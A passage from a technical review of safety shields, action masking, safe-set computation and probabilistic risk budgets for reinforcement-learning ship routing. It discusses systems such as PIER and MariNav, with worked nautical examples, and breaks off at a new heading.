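The supplementary experiment hints at what PIER does in such cases. A version trained without information on wave risk failed on two of the three routes in the island basin, with 291 to 293 *interventions* (times the shield changed the action). Each run had a limit of 300 steps, yet Bora and colleagues list travel times of only 7 and 9 hours for the two failures. Because 7 + 293 and 9 + 291 both equal 300, the ship may have stood still each time the shield intervened, without adding to its travel time. This is weak evidence, since a version with no shield also failed on one of those routes with a time of 9 hours. Standing still also isn't a safe default at sea,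 because a stopped ship drifts and can swing side-on to the waves.

Shields with formal guarantees use a stricter test to avoid running out of safe actions. The check that Krasowski and colleagues describe approves an action only if every state it could lead to also has an approved action. By induction, a ship that starts with an approved action always has another. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield computed with their method always leaves at least one action available, as long as its model of the environment is correct. PIER's shield tests whether the next position is permitted, but not whether the ship can continue safely from there. It could approve a step into a narrowing bay where, an hour later, every available turn leads ashore.

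A shield can also judge each action relative to the safest one available. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) has a setting between 0 and 1. At 0 it blocks nothing, and at 1 it allows only the safest actions. It never blocks the safest action, however dangerous. This rule suits waves, because a ship caught in a storm still has to steer somewhere and should take the least dangerous course. It doesn't suit land, because it would allow an action even if every action would ground the ship. A ship's shield could apply the relative rule to waves, forbid any action that would ground the ship, and call the crew if no action clears the land.

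### Whether the shielded policy stays optimal

The claim that PIER's policy remains optimal among safe actions also depends on the fallback rule. Suppose the ship is heading 090° toward a port due east, on the far side of a peninsula. The shield blocks 075°, 090°, 105° and 120°. A heading of 060° leads into a bay with no eastern exit, and 150° leads around the southern tip. The policy estimates a total reward of −140 through the bay and −95 around the tip.

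A fallback that steers toward the destination chooses 060° because that heading makes 10.4 miles of progress, compared with 6 for 150°. The ship enters the bay, although the policy's estimate for 060° is 45 points worse. It will probably have to turn back, and the same rule may then send it in again.

The next-best rule would choose 150°. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a version in which the learner ranks its actions and the shield takes the first safe one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning, which estimates a value for every action, so the shield can take the allowed action with the highest value. This rule follows the policy's ranking, but it doesn't guarantee the best safe route. If the policy learned its values without the shield, the −95 for the southern route may depend on a shortcut that the shield will block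 three hours later.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give conditions under which such a guarantee does hold. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the system within the *safe set*, the states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. Let $f(s,a)$ be the action that the shield outputs when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. A perfect shield satisfies

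$$f(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{for every } a, \qquad f(s,a) = a\ \text{whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The shield always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. By the theorem, a policy that is optimal in an environment where every action passes through this shield scores as well as the best safe policy when run through the same shield. If the policy is within some small amount of optimal, its score is within that same amount of the best safe policy's. This holds because the policy can carry out any safe action by proposing it, and no proposal can produce an unsafe one. The choice of fallback doesn't affect this result, because an optimal policy never needs a poor fallback.

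PIER doesn't meet these conditions. Its shield checks only one step ahead, so it can allow actions that lead out of the safe set. Bora and colleagues also apply the shield only when they test the finished policy on voyages, so the policy isn't trained to be optimal with the shield in place.

### Training with the shield in place

Even PIER may not fully separate training from shielding. Bora and colleagues say that the noisy goal-directed runs in the training data were "optionally filtered" through the shield. They don't say whether they filtered the final dataset this way, or which action they recorded after the shield intervened.

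Which action the dataset records affects what the policy learns. Suppose the controller in one of these runs steers at a headland and the shield sends the ship round it. If the dataset records the action the ship carried out, the policy learns from a safe turn. If it records the controller's proposal with the result of the shield's correction, steering at the headland appears to lead safely round it, and the policy may learn to rely on the shield. Krasowski and colleagues list both ways of recording a step, and suggest that recording the action carried out may suit methods that learn from other policies' data, as PIER's does.

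Other researchers include the shield in training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed dataset to estimate the worst-case probability that each action will lead to a violation, then limits which actions the policy can choose while it learns. In work on robots, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same shield in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. Bora and colleagues' objection to safety terms in the reward doesn't rule this out, because a shield can change actions during training without adding a term to the reward.

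In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the difference on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight, a task scored out of 250. Their shield corrected the drone's controls 50 times a second, so the figures may not apply to hourly routing.

| Training | Score with the shield | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 200.2 | 222.1 |
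| Shield, safe starting positions and a small penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| The same, with a penalty ten times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Adding the shield to a policy trained without it lowered performance by 22 points. The policy repeatedly chose actions that would break the limits, and the shield blocked them, which made the flight jerky. On a ship, this could produce a zigzag course, with the policy turning toward a headland each hour and the shield turning the ship away again.

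Training with the shield recovered most of the loss, but the policy with the small penalty was almost useless without the shield. With the larger penalty, the average score no longer depended on the shield, though every version still broke limits when it flew unshielded. A routing policy trained this way could be more dangerous than PIER's if the crew switched the shield off.

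## Removing forbidden moves before the policy chooses

Action masking removes forbidden moves before the policy chooses, whereas PIER's shield corrects the policy's choice afterwards. Researchers usually apply the mask during training as well as after it, which changes what the policy learns.

### How a mask changes the probabilities

Masking suits policies that give each action a probability and then pick one at random. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the action is permitted and 0 if it is forbidden. Setting the forbidden actions to zero and rescaling the rest gives

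$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, m(s,a')}$$

Suppose a ship is in a hexagonal cell with six neighbours, and the northeast and southeast ones are land. The policy gives those two a combined probability of 0.40, so the mask divides each of the other four probabilities by 0.60. The last two columns show how training would adjust the policy's score for each move if the ship went north and did well.

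| Neighbour | Before masking | After masking | Adjustment without a mask | Adjustment with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Northeast (land) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Southeast (land) | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| South | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Southwest | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Northwest | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The network outputs a score $z_a$, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns it into a probability proportional to $e^{z_a}$. Programmers usually apply the mask before the softmax, by adding a large negative number to the logit of each forbidden action. This makes the action's probability practically zero, and the result matches the formula.

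The zeros in the last column mean that the policy learns nothing about a move while it is masked. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove that these adjustments are still correct for training the masked policy. They also tested an easy mistake, choosing moves with the masked probabilities but training with the unmasked ones. On their largest game map, the policy trained this way needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

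If every move is forbidden, the formula divides zero by zero. With the logit method, rounding wipes out the differences between the six logits, leaving them all at the same huge negative number, so the softmax gives each move a probability of one in six. The ship then makes a random forbidden move, and the program reports no error. A shield should test for this case before it applies the mask.

### MariNav in the Gulf of St. Lawrence

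Vaidheeswaran and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used masking in learned ship routing. Their MariNav policy moves a ship between neighbouring cells on a grid of 8,687 hexagons. Each move covers about 3.5 nautical miles at 8, 11, 14, 18 or 22 knots, which takes 10 to 26 minutes. The policy's input is eight numbers: the ship's latitude and longitude, its speed, the wind direction, and the coordinates of the start and destination.

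The mask comes from a graph, a network in which cells are points and possible moves are links between them. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues built it from the 2024 tracks of cargo ships and tankers, and gave each link a weight based on how often ships used it. The mask has three rules:

1. The ship may move only to a cell that the graph links to its present one.
2. The ship may not return to the cell it has just left.
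3. On the first move, if the starting cell has six neighbours, the ship may not take the link with the lowest weight.

Only the first rule keeps the ship off land, while the other two discourage wandering. The mask does not account for weather, so the policy can still choose a cell with wind above 10 m/s, but it receives a one-point penalty.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained each version of the policy three times, for ten million steps each time. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The table shows the average return over the last 100 voyages.

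| Version | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.03 ± 2.45 | −1556.56 ± 10.06 |
| PPO with the last eight observations as input | 60.94 ± 6.48 | −1473.87 ± 97.44 |
| PPO with a bonus for exploring | −6.97 ± 100.92 | −1548.69 ± 14.67 |
| PPO with a memory network | −40.47 ± 60.22 | −1706.98 ± 14.00 |

The gap of 1,625 points in the first row mostly reflects the size of the penalty for an invalid move. Without the mask, such a move ended the voyage and scored −1,900. If failed voyages scored −1,900 in total and the rest scored as well as the masked policy's, the unmasked policy's average of −1,556.56 means that about 83% of its voyages failed. With a penalty of −100, the same voyages would have averaged about −71, reducing the gap to 139 points.

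The gap can be much smaller when invalid actions do less harm. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Craftax, a survival game in which an invalid action usually does nothing. Their strongest network scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one.

MariNav's result is still good evidence against relying on penalties. The unmasked policies were still making invalid moves often after ten million steps, even though the penalty was far larger than anything else in the reward. Arrival rates and a count of the invalid moves that led onto land would show more clearly how much masking helps navigation. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues themselves call for measures beyond the return, such as fuel use and delay.

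The MariNav paper also reports that the masked policy scored higher on average than A*, other planners and the routes ships actually sailed. But the score was MariNav's reward, which the policy was trained to maximize. The planners minimized a different objective, and the real routes depended on cargo, schedules and regulations.

### What a traffic graph leaves out

A move that MariNav's mask permits is possible on the graph, but it may not be safe at sea. A link may exist because a lightly loaded coaster crossed a bank at high tide, and the mask would let a deep-draught tanker take the same route. Links also have no direction, so the mask can't enforce a one-way traffic lane.

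Some links may not match any real passage, because Vaidheeswaran and colleagues drew straight lines between ships' reported positions, which were sometimes an hour or more apart. A ship at 14 knots covers 14 nautical miles in an hour, or about four cells. If it rounded a narrow spit in that time, the straight line could cross the spit and link two cells that have land between them.

The paper is also unclear about how much water the graph rules out. It describes the graph as a record of traffic, but says that a link joins any two adjacent cells. If links exist only where ships sailed, the mask blocks safe water that no ship used in 2024. If every adjacent pair has a link, traffic affects only the weights, and where the ship may go depends only on the coastline.

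### Trapped in an inlet

The ban on returning to the previous cell can leave a ship with no legal move. Suppose an inlet is one cell long, and five of that cell's six neighbours are land. Once a ship enters, the mask forbids five moves because they lead onto land and the sixth because it leads back to the previous cell, even though the ship is in safe water with open sea behind it.

Because the ship may not return to the previous cell, it is trapped as soon as it enters an inlet three cells long. It can only move from the first cell to the second and then to the third, where it has no moves left. The policy has little chance of learning to avoid this, because its eight inputs don't include the previous cell. A port at the head of the inlet isn't a problem, since the voyage ends there. For other inlets, the simplest fix is to lift the ban whenever it would remove the last open move.

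The more moves a mask forbids, the more easily a craft can get stuck. Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026), in *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning*, trained a policy for surveillance craft that must visit every cell of an area once and return to base. Their mask forbids every cell the craft has already visited, so a craft can easily surround itself with its own track. During training, the policy earns 100 points for completing the task and loses 40 for getting stuck. The training program also searches the remaining cells and ends a run early if the craft can no longer reach them all.

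The trained policy completed 99.1% of 1,000 new maps, while the best simple rule completed 46.0%. The policy failed on the other nine maps even though the mask allowed only legal moves.

### Masks in Arctic shipping

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) use a similar mask in *Does Latent Context Help?*, where they try to infer what ships were aiming for from 3,186 voyages through the Canadian Arctic. They don't propose to steer a ship. Their graph has 14,206 cells and 39,053 links. The policy chooses only a direction, and its seven actions are to stay in place or move to one of six neighbouring cells.

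The mask adds −10⁹ to the logit of each missing move at coastal cells and at pentagons, which the grid needs in a few places because hexagons alone can't cover a sphere. The models and the random policy they are compared with all use the same mask, so no model gains an advantage by having fewer moves to choose from.

The "stay" action ensures that the ship always has a legal move, so the formula never divides by zero, but stopping is not a safe default at sea.

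The mask removes few moves. A cell has 5.5 open neighbours on average, so most decisions are the same with or without it. Ice thickness and concentration are inputs to the models, but the mask doesn't use them, so a cell full of thick ice stays open. For real decision support, the paper recommends turning known operational requirements into explicit constraints, and a limit on ice would be an obvious one.

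Legal moves also don't guarantee a sensible voyage. Two of the models produced routes 12 to 14 times the correct length. New policies trained on what those models had inferred got ships to their destinations on about 59% of voyages, compared with 9% for random legal moves.

### Penalising land crossings instead

*Towards Long-Horizon Vessel Trajectory and Destination Forecasting with Reasoning Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting models in which land affects only the training reward. The models read 60 days of a ship's history and write out its position for each of the next 30 days. During training, a program checks each forecast and gives it a fixed score of −0.5, on a scale that runs up to 1, if the route crosses land or the ship travels more than about 1,333 km in a day.

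This teaches the model to avoid land, but the trained model can still output a position on land. If the output is only a forecast, someone can discard it. A routing system could reuse the checking program to reject bad routes and request new ones, but the ship would have no safe route until the model produced one.

### Training with a mask or adding a shield later

Masking during training prevents a problem that Zabounidis and colleagues call valid action suppression. Suppose a ship must sail east along a coast with land to the north, then turn north into a strait. Without a mask, the policy sometimes turns the ship north along the coast, the ship runs aground, and training lowers the score for turning north there. The same network parameters produce the scores in every cell, so the score for turning north also falls at the strait, before the ship has ever reached it.

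Zabounidis and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that the probability of the needed move is then at most

$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the total suppression built up during training. With six moves and $K = 5$, the policy would turn north at the strait about once in 900 tries. In Craftax, the probability of going down a staircase when standing on one fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000.

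A mask avoids this because forbidden moves don't lower any scores. The drawback is that the policy never has to learn where those moves are forbidden, so it may depend completely on the mask. Two sets of experiments on games removed the mask after training:

| Task | Score with mask | Score after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-gathering game, 4 × 4 map | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| Resource-gathering game, 24 × 24 map | 40.0 | 17.4 |
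| Craftax | 45.6 | −0.9 |

Huang and Ontañón conclude from their resource-gathering tests that their policy still behaved usefully without its mask. Even the mildest of these results would be unacceptable on a ship, because one invalid move can run it aground.

Zabounidis and colleagues suggest also training the network to predict which actions are valid. In Craftax, this predictor was 99% accurate, and the policy scored 43.2 using its predictions instead of the true mask. A 1% error rate is far too high for keeping a ship off land, and a chart lookup takes little compute. The predictor could still serve as a cross-check, since a disagreement with the mask might reveal an error in either.

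Policies also come to depend on other kinds of shield when trained with them. *Learning When to Act* (2026) covers simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, in which the policy also decides how long to wait before acting again. Policies trained with a shield learned to wait longer, while those trained without one needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps. The shield made the longer waits safe, so removing it later would take away that protection.

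A shield added after training, like PIER's, works with any policy, and its designer can change it without retraining the policy. But such a shield can lower performance, as one did on the simulated drone, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same warning. For a new routing policy, it makes more sense to train with the mask and keep it on at sea.

### When the map changes

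Either kind of shield can use a new map immediately, but the policy was trained on the old one. Suppose a wreck closes a channel that the policy has always used. The new mask keeps the ship out of the channel, but the policy may still steer for the entrance and then wander outside it. Neither MariNav's inputs nor PIER's include a map, so neither policy can detect the change.

Problems can also arise when dredging opens a cell that was forbidden throughout training. The policy has never learned whether to enter that cell, so the score it gives the cell depends on what it learned elsewhere and could be very high or very low.

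One solution is to give the policy the map as an input. Sepúlveda and Ruz do this, so their policy can handle new maps without retraining, though their maps had only 28 to 46 cells. If the map is not an input, the operator should retrain the policy after any large change and test it on the affected routes.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) offers some theoretical help with smaller changes. It studies learners that have to discover the mask by trying actions. In small simulated problems, knowing an old mask made a similar new one easier to learn, but the advantage faded as the masks became less similar. A ship can't learn this way at sea because it would have to make a forbidden move to discover that it was forbidden. The method could suit a simulator in which checking each move takes a long time.

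*Follow the STARs* (2025) gives conditions under which a shield can add new rules to a trained policy while keeping its discounted reward close to the original. The result holds only if the ship can still satisfy those rules from every state. It could therefore apply to an order to call at an extra port, but not to a new ban on entering certain waters, which the paper's approach would build into training.

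### Tools for building shields

Until recently, anyone who wanted a shield with formal guarantees had to connect specialised verification software to their training program by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety rule and a limit on risk. Before training starts, the library calculates the risk of every action in every state, assuming the safest possible actions follow.

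In one of their examples, the shield permits an action only if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 5%. This rule could detect the three-cell inlet, which a mask that checks only the next cell would miss.

The library can apply the result as a mask or replace unsafe actions after the policy has chosen. Replacement works with any learning method, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it may bias what the policy learns. If no action meets the limit, the mask permits the least risky ones, which suits wave limits better than land avoidance.

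Pranger and Könighofer trained policies to cross slippery ground beside lava, with and without a shield. The unshielded policy eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The shielded policies rarely fell in, and a few falls were expected because their risk limits were 1% and 0.1%.

The main obstacle for ship routing is the number of states. TempestPy lists every state, which its developers say restricts it to small problems. MariNav's 8,687 cells, each with up to six possible previous cells, give about 52,000 states. Adding a separate weather map for each hour of a ten-day voyage raises the total to 12.5 million, before counting the ship's speed or forecast uncertainty.

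## Dead ends: computing where safety can be kept up

A shield that tests only the next step can let the ship enter a *dead end*, a state that breaks no constraint yet but from which the ship will eventually break one whatever it does. The shield may not run out of safe actions until hours after the action that led there. To prevent this, a shield has to compute the *safe set*, which contains the states from which the ship can stay safe indefinitely, and block any action that could take the ship out of it.

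### Deleting states until nothing changes

The computation works backwards from the states where the ship has run out of moves:

1. Start with every state in which the ship is in open water.
2. Delete each state that has no action certain to lead, through open water, to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

Let $S_0$ be the open states and $F(s,a)$ the set of states that action $a$ could lead to from state $s$. Each pass computes

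$$S_{k+1} = \{\, s \in S_k : F(s,a) \subseteq S_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

Because the number of states is finite, the passes eventually stop. Every remaining state has an action that is certain to lead to another remaining state, so the ship can continue safely forever. Alshiekh and colleagues call the set of these states the winning region of the game against the environment.

The map below has seven open cells and is surrounded by land. Cells B3 to B5 form a bay that is closed at its eastern end.

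| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | sea | sea | land | land | land |
| **B** | sea | sea | bay | bay | bay |

At each step the ship moves one cell, either straight ahead or after a 90° turn. It can't stop or reverse. Its options depend on its heading, so a state is a cell plus a heading, which gives 28 states.

| Pass | State deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B5, heading east | Land ahead and on both sides |
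| 2 | B4, heading east | The only open move leads to B5, heading east |
| 3 | B3, heading east | The only open move leads to B4, heading east |
| 4 | None | |

The other 25 states make up the safe set. A ship in B2 heading east can turn north and circle through A2, A1 and B1 indefinitely. A ship in B4 heading west can sail out of the bay, so B4 is safe on that heading even though it is a dead end on another. A shield that checks only the next cell would let the ship sail from B2 to B5, where it would have no permitted move left. A shield that uses the safe set blocks the move into B3.

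If the ship's destination is B5, the calculation needs an exception, because a harbour is often a closed bay. The designer can count arrival as permanently safe, and the algorithm then keeps all three eastbound states.

A ship can stay in the safe set without making progress, for example by circling in the open cells forever. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield which intervenes only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck there. Its proposed shield intervenes earlier, when any of the policy's next few steps could be unsafe, and simulates several steps ahead to find a better replacement action. In tests on small grids, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best route.

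### An inlet that PIER's ship can't leave

PIER's ship can't stop either. Its slowest speed is 7.2 knots, and it can turn by at most 60° at the start of each hour. Suppose it is sailing straight into a long inlet with parallel shores and a closed head, in calm water, and the shield checks the whole path of each step. The tightest way to reverse course takes three hours:

| Hour | Heading, relative to the way in | Distance further in | Distance across |
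|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3.6 miles | 6.2 miles |
| 2 | 120° | 0 miles | 12.5 miles |
| 3 | 180° | 7.2 miles back toward the sea | 12.5 miles |

The turn needs a width of about 12.5 nautical miles (2 × 7.2 × sin 60°). At 12 knots, it needs 20.8 nautical miles. Any closed inlet narrower than 12.5 nautical miles is therefore a dead end for a ship heading straight in, unless the ship's destination is inside.

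For example, a ship might enter an inlet 10 miles wide and 30 miles long, heading up the middle at 12 knots. The shield approves two full-speed steps because the water ahead is clear, which leaves the ship 6 miles from the head of the inlet. Even at 7.2 knots, the ship would then hit the head if it went straight or turned by 15° or 30°. A 60° turn would carry it 6.2 miles sideways, into a shore 5 miles away. The shield now has to block all 21 actions, and PIER's descriptions give no rule for that case. A shield that used the safe set would have turned the ship away before it reached the mouth.

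The 12.5-mile figure comes from PIER's hourly steps, since a real ship can turn round in about a mile. With ten-minute steps and the same turns per step, the ship would need only 2.1 miles. Modelling the ship's turns as wider than they really are rules out some usable water, but modelling them as tighter is dangerous because it marks dead ends as safe.

The calculation also needs smaller cells than PIER's, because whether a ship has room to turn can depend on its exact position within a six-mile cell. A 0.01° grid would have about 1.6 million cells. With 24 headings, 15° apart, it would have about 38 million states, and each pass would check at most 800 million actions. An operator could run the calculation ashore for each new map and store the result in about 5 MB, at one bit per state.

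### A margin for drift and position error

So far, each action has led to exactly one position. At sea, currents carry the ship along, the wind pushes it sideways (leeway), and neither the steering nor the position fix is exact. A shield can treat these effects as a worst-case disturbance by assuming a limit on their combined size and letting $F(s,a)$ include every position within that distance of the predicted one.

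The calculation for a ship that holds its heading for an hour might look like this. The limits are illustrative, and each ship and sea area needs its own.

| Source of error | Assumed limit | Distance after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 knot | 1.0 mile |
| Leeway | 0.5 knots | 0.5 miles |
| Steering | 2° off course at 12 knots | 0.4 miles |
| Position fix | 0.1 mile | 0.1 mile |
| **Total** | | **2.0 miles** |

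Taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors would give 1.2 miles here, which is too small for a hard constraint. Engineers often combine independent errors with this method, but these errors can all point in the same direction, and they aren't fully independent because wind drives both leeway and surface currents.

The safe set shrinks considerably if the ship can drift up to 2 miles each hour. Reversing course takes three hours, and the ship could drift toward the far shore the whole time, so the turn needs 12.5 + 3 × 2, or 18.5 miles. An inlet 15 miles wide, which is in the safe set in calm water, becomes a dead end.

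PIER's data would make it hard to choose these limits. Bora and colleagues use daily currents on a 0.25° grid, with values 15 miles apart from north to south. Daily values can't show a tidal stream that reverses about every six hours. Their ship-speed model has a typical error of 2.3 knots, which would put the ship 2.3 miles from its predicted position after an hour. Much of that error comes from crews' choices of engine setting, which a shield on board could read directly, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller. But the shield would still need an upper limit on the error, which a typical error doesn't provide.

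The margin can be smaller if the autopilot follows a line on the chart, because it then corrects for drift continuously. An autopilot that only holds a heading lets the drift build up for the whole hour.

If a ship loses its satellite position, the uncertainty about where it is grows with time. Suppose the last fix puts the ship 9 miles off a straight coast, sailing parallel to it, and the uncertainty grows by 2 miles an hour. After five hours the ship could be ashore. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, describe a shield for this kind of problem that keeps a list of every state the system could be in and allows only actions that are safe from all of them. In this example, it would turn the ship out to sea well before five hours had passed.

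The difficulty is that the number of possible lists doubles with each extra state. Carr and colleagues divided the map into parts and computed a smaller shield for each, which let them handle environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods. For a ship with a working position fix, a circle around the fix is much simpler.

### Limits that change during the voyage

A storm can turn a safe bay into a dead end, so the shield needs a separate safe set for each hour. An action is safe only if every possible result lies in the next hour's set. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* defines safety this way. If the limits are known in advance, a computer can work out the sets backwards from the last hour of the forecast.

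Suppose a forecast puts waves above the ship's limit throughout a gulf from hour 10. A ship six hours from the mouth is in the safe set until hour 4. If it is still there after hour 4, it is in a dead end, even though the water around it will stay calm until hour 10. A shield limited to PIER's inputs could check only the present weather, so it couldn't detect this. PIER's independence from forecasts therefore has a drawback, because a shield needs a forecast to compute a safe set for waves.

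The sets of safe states also have to allow for forecast errors. If they allow for every storm that could develop, there may be no safe states left.

### Allowing a small risk

A *probabilistic shield* replaces certainty with a limit on risk. It begins by computing the lowest achievable probability $\beta(s)$ of ever breaking a constraint, starting from each state $s$. This is 1 if the state already breaks one. Otherwise

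$$\beta(s) = \min_a q(s,a), \qquad q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The risk of an action, $q(s,a)$, assumes that the ship takes the safest possible actions afterwards.

Suppose an inshore course has a 2% chance of engine failure near the rocks, where even the best response leaves a 30% chance of grounding. Its grounding risk is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%, compared with 0.05% for the offshore course. A shield with a fixed risk limit of 1% allows both courses.

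The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* instead uses a relative limit, allowing an action if $\delta\, q(s,a) \le \beta(s)$. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The limit here is 0.1%, so this shield allows only the offshore course. If the safest action had no risk, the shield would block every action with any risk.

The usual way to calculate $\beta$ starts from zero and applies the equation repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time. Stopping early underestimates the risk. If a ship unavoidably faces a 1% chance of grounding in each of the next 50 hours, its true risk is 39%, but the estimate after ten repetitions is 10%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses methods that calculate an upper limit on $\beta$, so any remaining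 error makes the shield stricter.

### How small risks add up

A limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole voyage. PIER's simulated voyages from Galveston to Key West took about 63 hours. If the policy took a 1% risk of grounding every hour, the total would be

$$1 - 0.99^{63} \approx 47\%$$

With a limit of 0.1% an hour, the total risk over the voyage would still be 6%. Keeping the total to 0.1% would require a limit of about 0.0016% an hour, but that would also block a single well-judged risk on an otherwise safe voyage.

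*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be retold as a voyage past three hazards, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The ship can avoid the first two but not the third. Its total risk is 10% if it avoids both, 19% if it takes one, and 27.1% if it takes both. With a limit of 20%, the ship may take either avoidable risk but not both, so whether it may take the second depends on whether it took the first. A shield that considers only the present state can still enforce the limit by always blocking the same one of the two risks, but it blocks that risk even for a ship that avoids the other.

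Heck and colleagues prove that once some risk is allowed, even a shield with a complete memory cannot both keep every policy within the risk limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. In a nautical version of their proof, the wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, and in either case the policy may choose a course that is certain to wreck the ship. The limit is a 50% chance of wreck, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

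A policy that chooses the fatal course only in an east wind, or only in a west wind, has a risk of exactly 50%. One that chooses it in both winds has a risk of 100%. The shield detects only the wind that is blowing. If it allows the fatal course in both winds, it fails to stop the policy with 100% risk. If it blocks the course in either wind, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. When no risk is allowed, a shield built from the safe set can meet both requirements.

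Heck and colleagues then build shields that remember past choices and guarantee the overall limit, at the cost of blocking some acceptable policies. They tested them on small simulated problems. In one, a delivery drone could crash into other drones, and the limit on its total risk was 20%:

| Shield | Risk of a crash | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on each action | 24% | 100% |
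| With memory, built from recorded runs | 20% | 66% |
| With memory, built during use | 16% | 54% |

The shield with a limit on each action let the drone exceed the overall limit. It did far worse on a battery-management problem, where the shielded policy failed 48% of the time against a limit of 1%. The shields with memory kept to the limit and still allowed far more than the strict one. A shield built during use should change only between voyages, because Heck and colleagues prove that updating it at every step can let through a policy that breaks the limit.

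### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues include the remaining risk budget in the ship's state. The budget starts at, say, 1%. Whenever the policy chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible outcome. The probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed the current budget, and no outcome can receive less than its lowest achievable risk.

Suppose an action leads to fair weather with probability 0.9 and to a storm with probability 0.1, and the lowest achievable risk in the storm is 4%. The shield must allow a 4% risk in the storm, which uses 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4 percentage points, of the 1% budget. The remaining 0.6 points allow a risk of 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67%, in fair weather. If the lowest achievable risk in the storm were 11%, it would use 1.1 points, which is more than the budget, and the shield would block the action.

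Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk then stays below the starting budget during and after training. The proof assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Nobody knows them exactly for a ship in weather, so the guarantee applies only to the model of the voyage.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses part of this problem by estimating the probabilities from records and adding a margin of error. For an action recorded $N$ times in the same state, the margin on each probability is

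$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the allowed chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. In a model with 100,000 possible transitions, 90% confidence in the whole model requires $\delta_T = 10^{-6}$. Reducing the margin to one percentage point then takes about 73,000 records of the same action in the same state. A margin of 0.1 points takes 7.3 million. Groundings are rare enough that voyage records alone will never supply this much data, so a ship's shield needs a physical model of drift and steering as well. The method also limits risk only from the present state onward. It ignores risks already taken, so it doesn't cap the total for a voyage.

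Other designs learn the risk itself. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a risk budget with a learned estimate of future cost and needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate and limits the average cost, not the cost of each run. If the average wave exposure had to stay below 100, half the voyages could reach 150 as long as the rest stayed below 50. That may be acceptable for hull fatigue, which builds up over years, but not for running aground.

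*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also uses budgets in offline learning, and its tests include real ship traffic. The data contain about 125,000 ship tracks, most lasting around 20 minutes, with a position every ten seconds. Each ship's inputs include the positions of its ten nearest neighbours. The task is therefore steering through traffic, and the results provide little evidence about whole voyages.

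### When every action breaks a constraint

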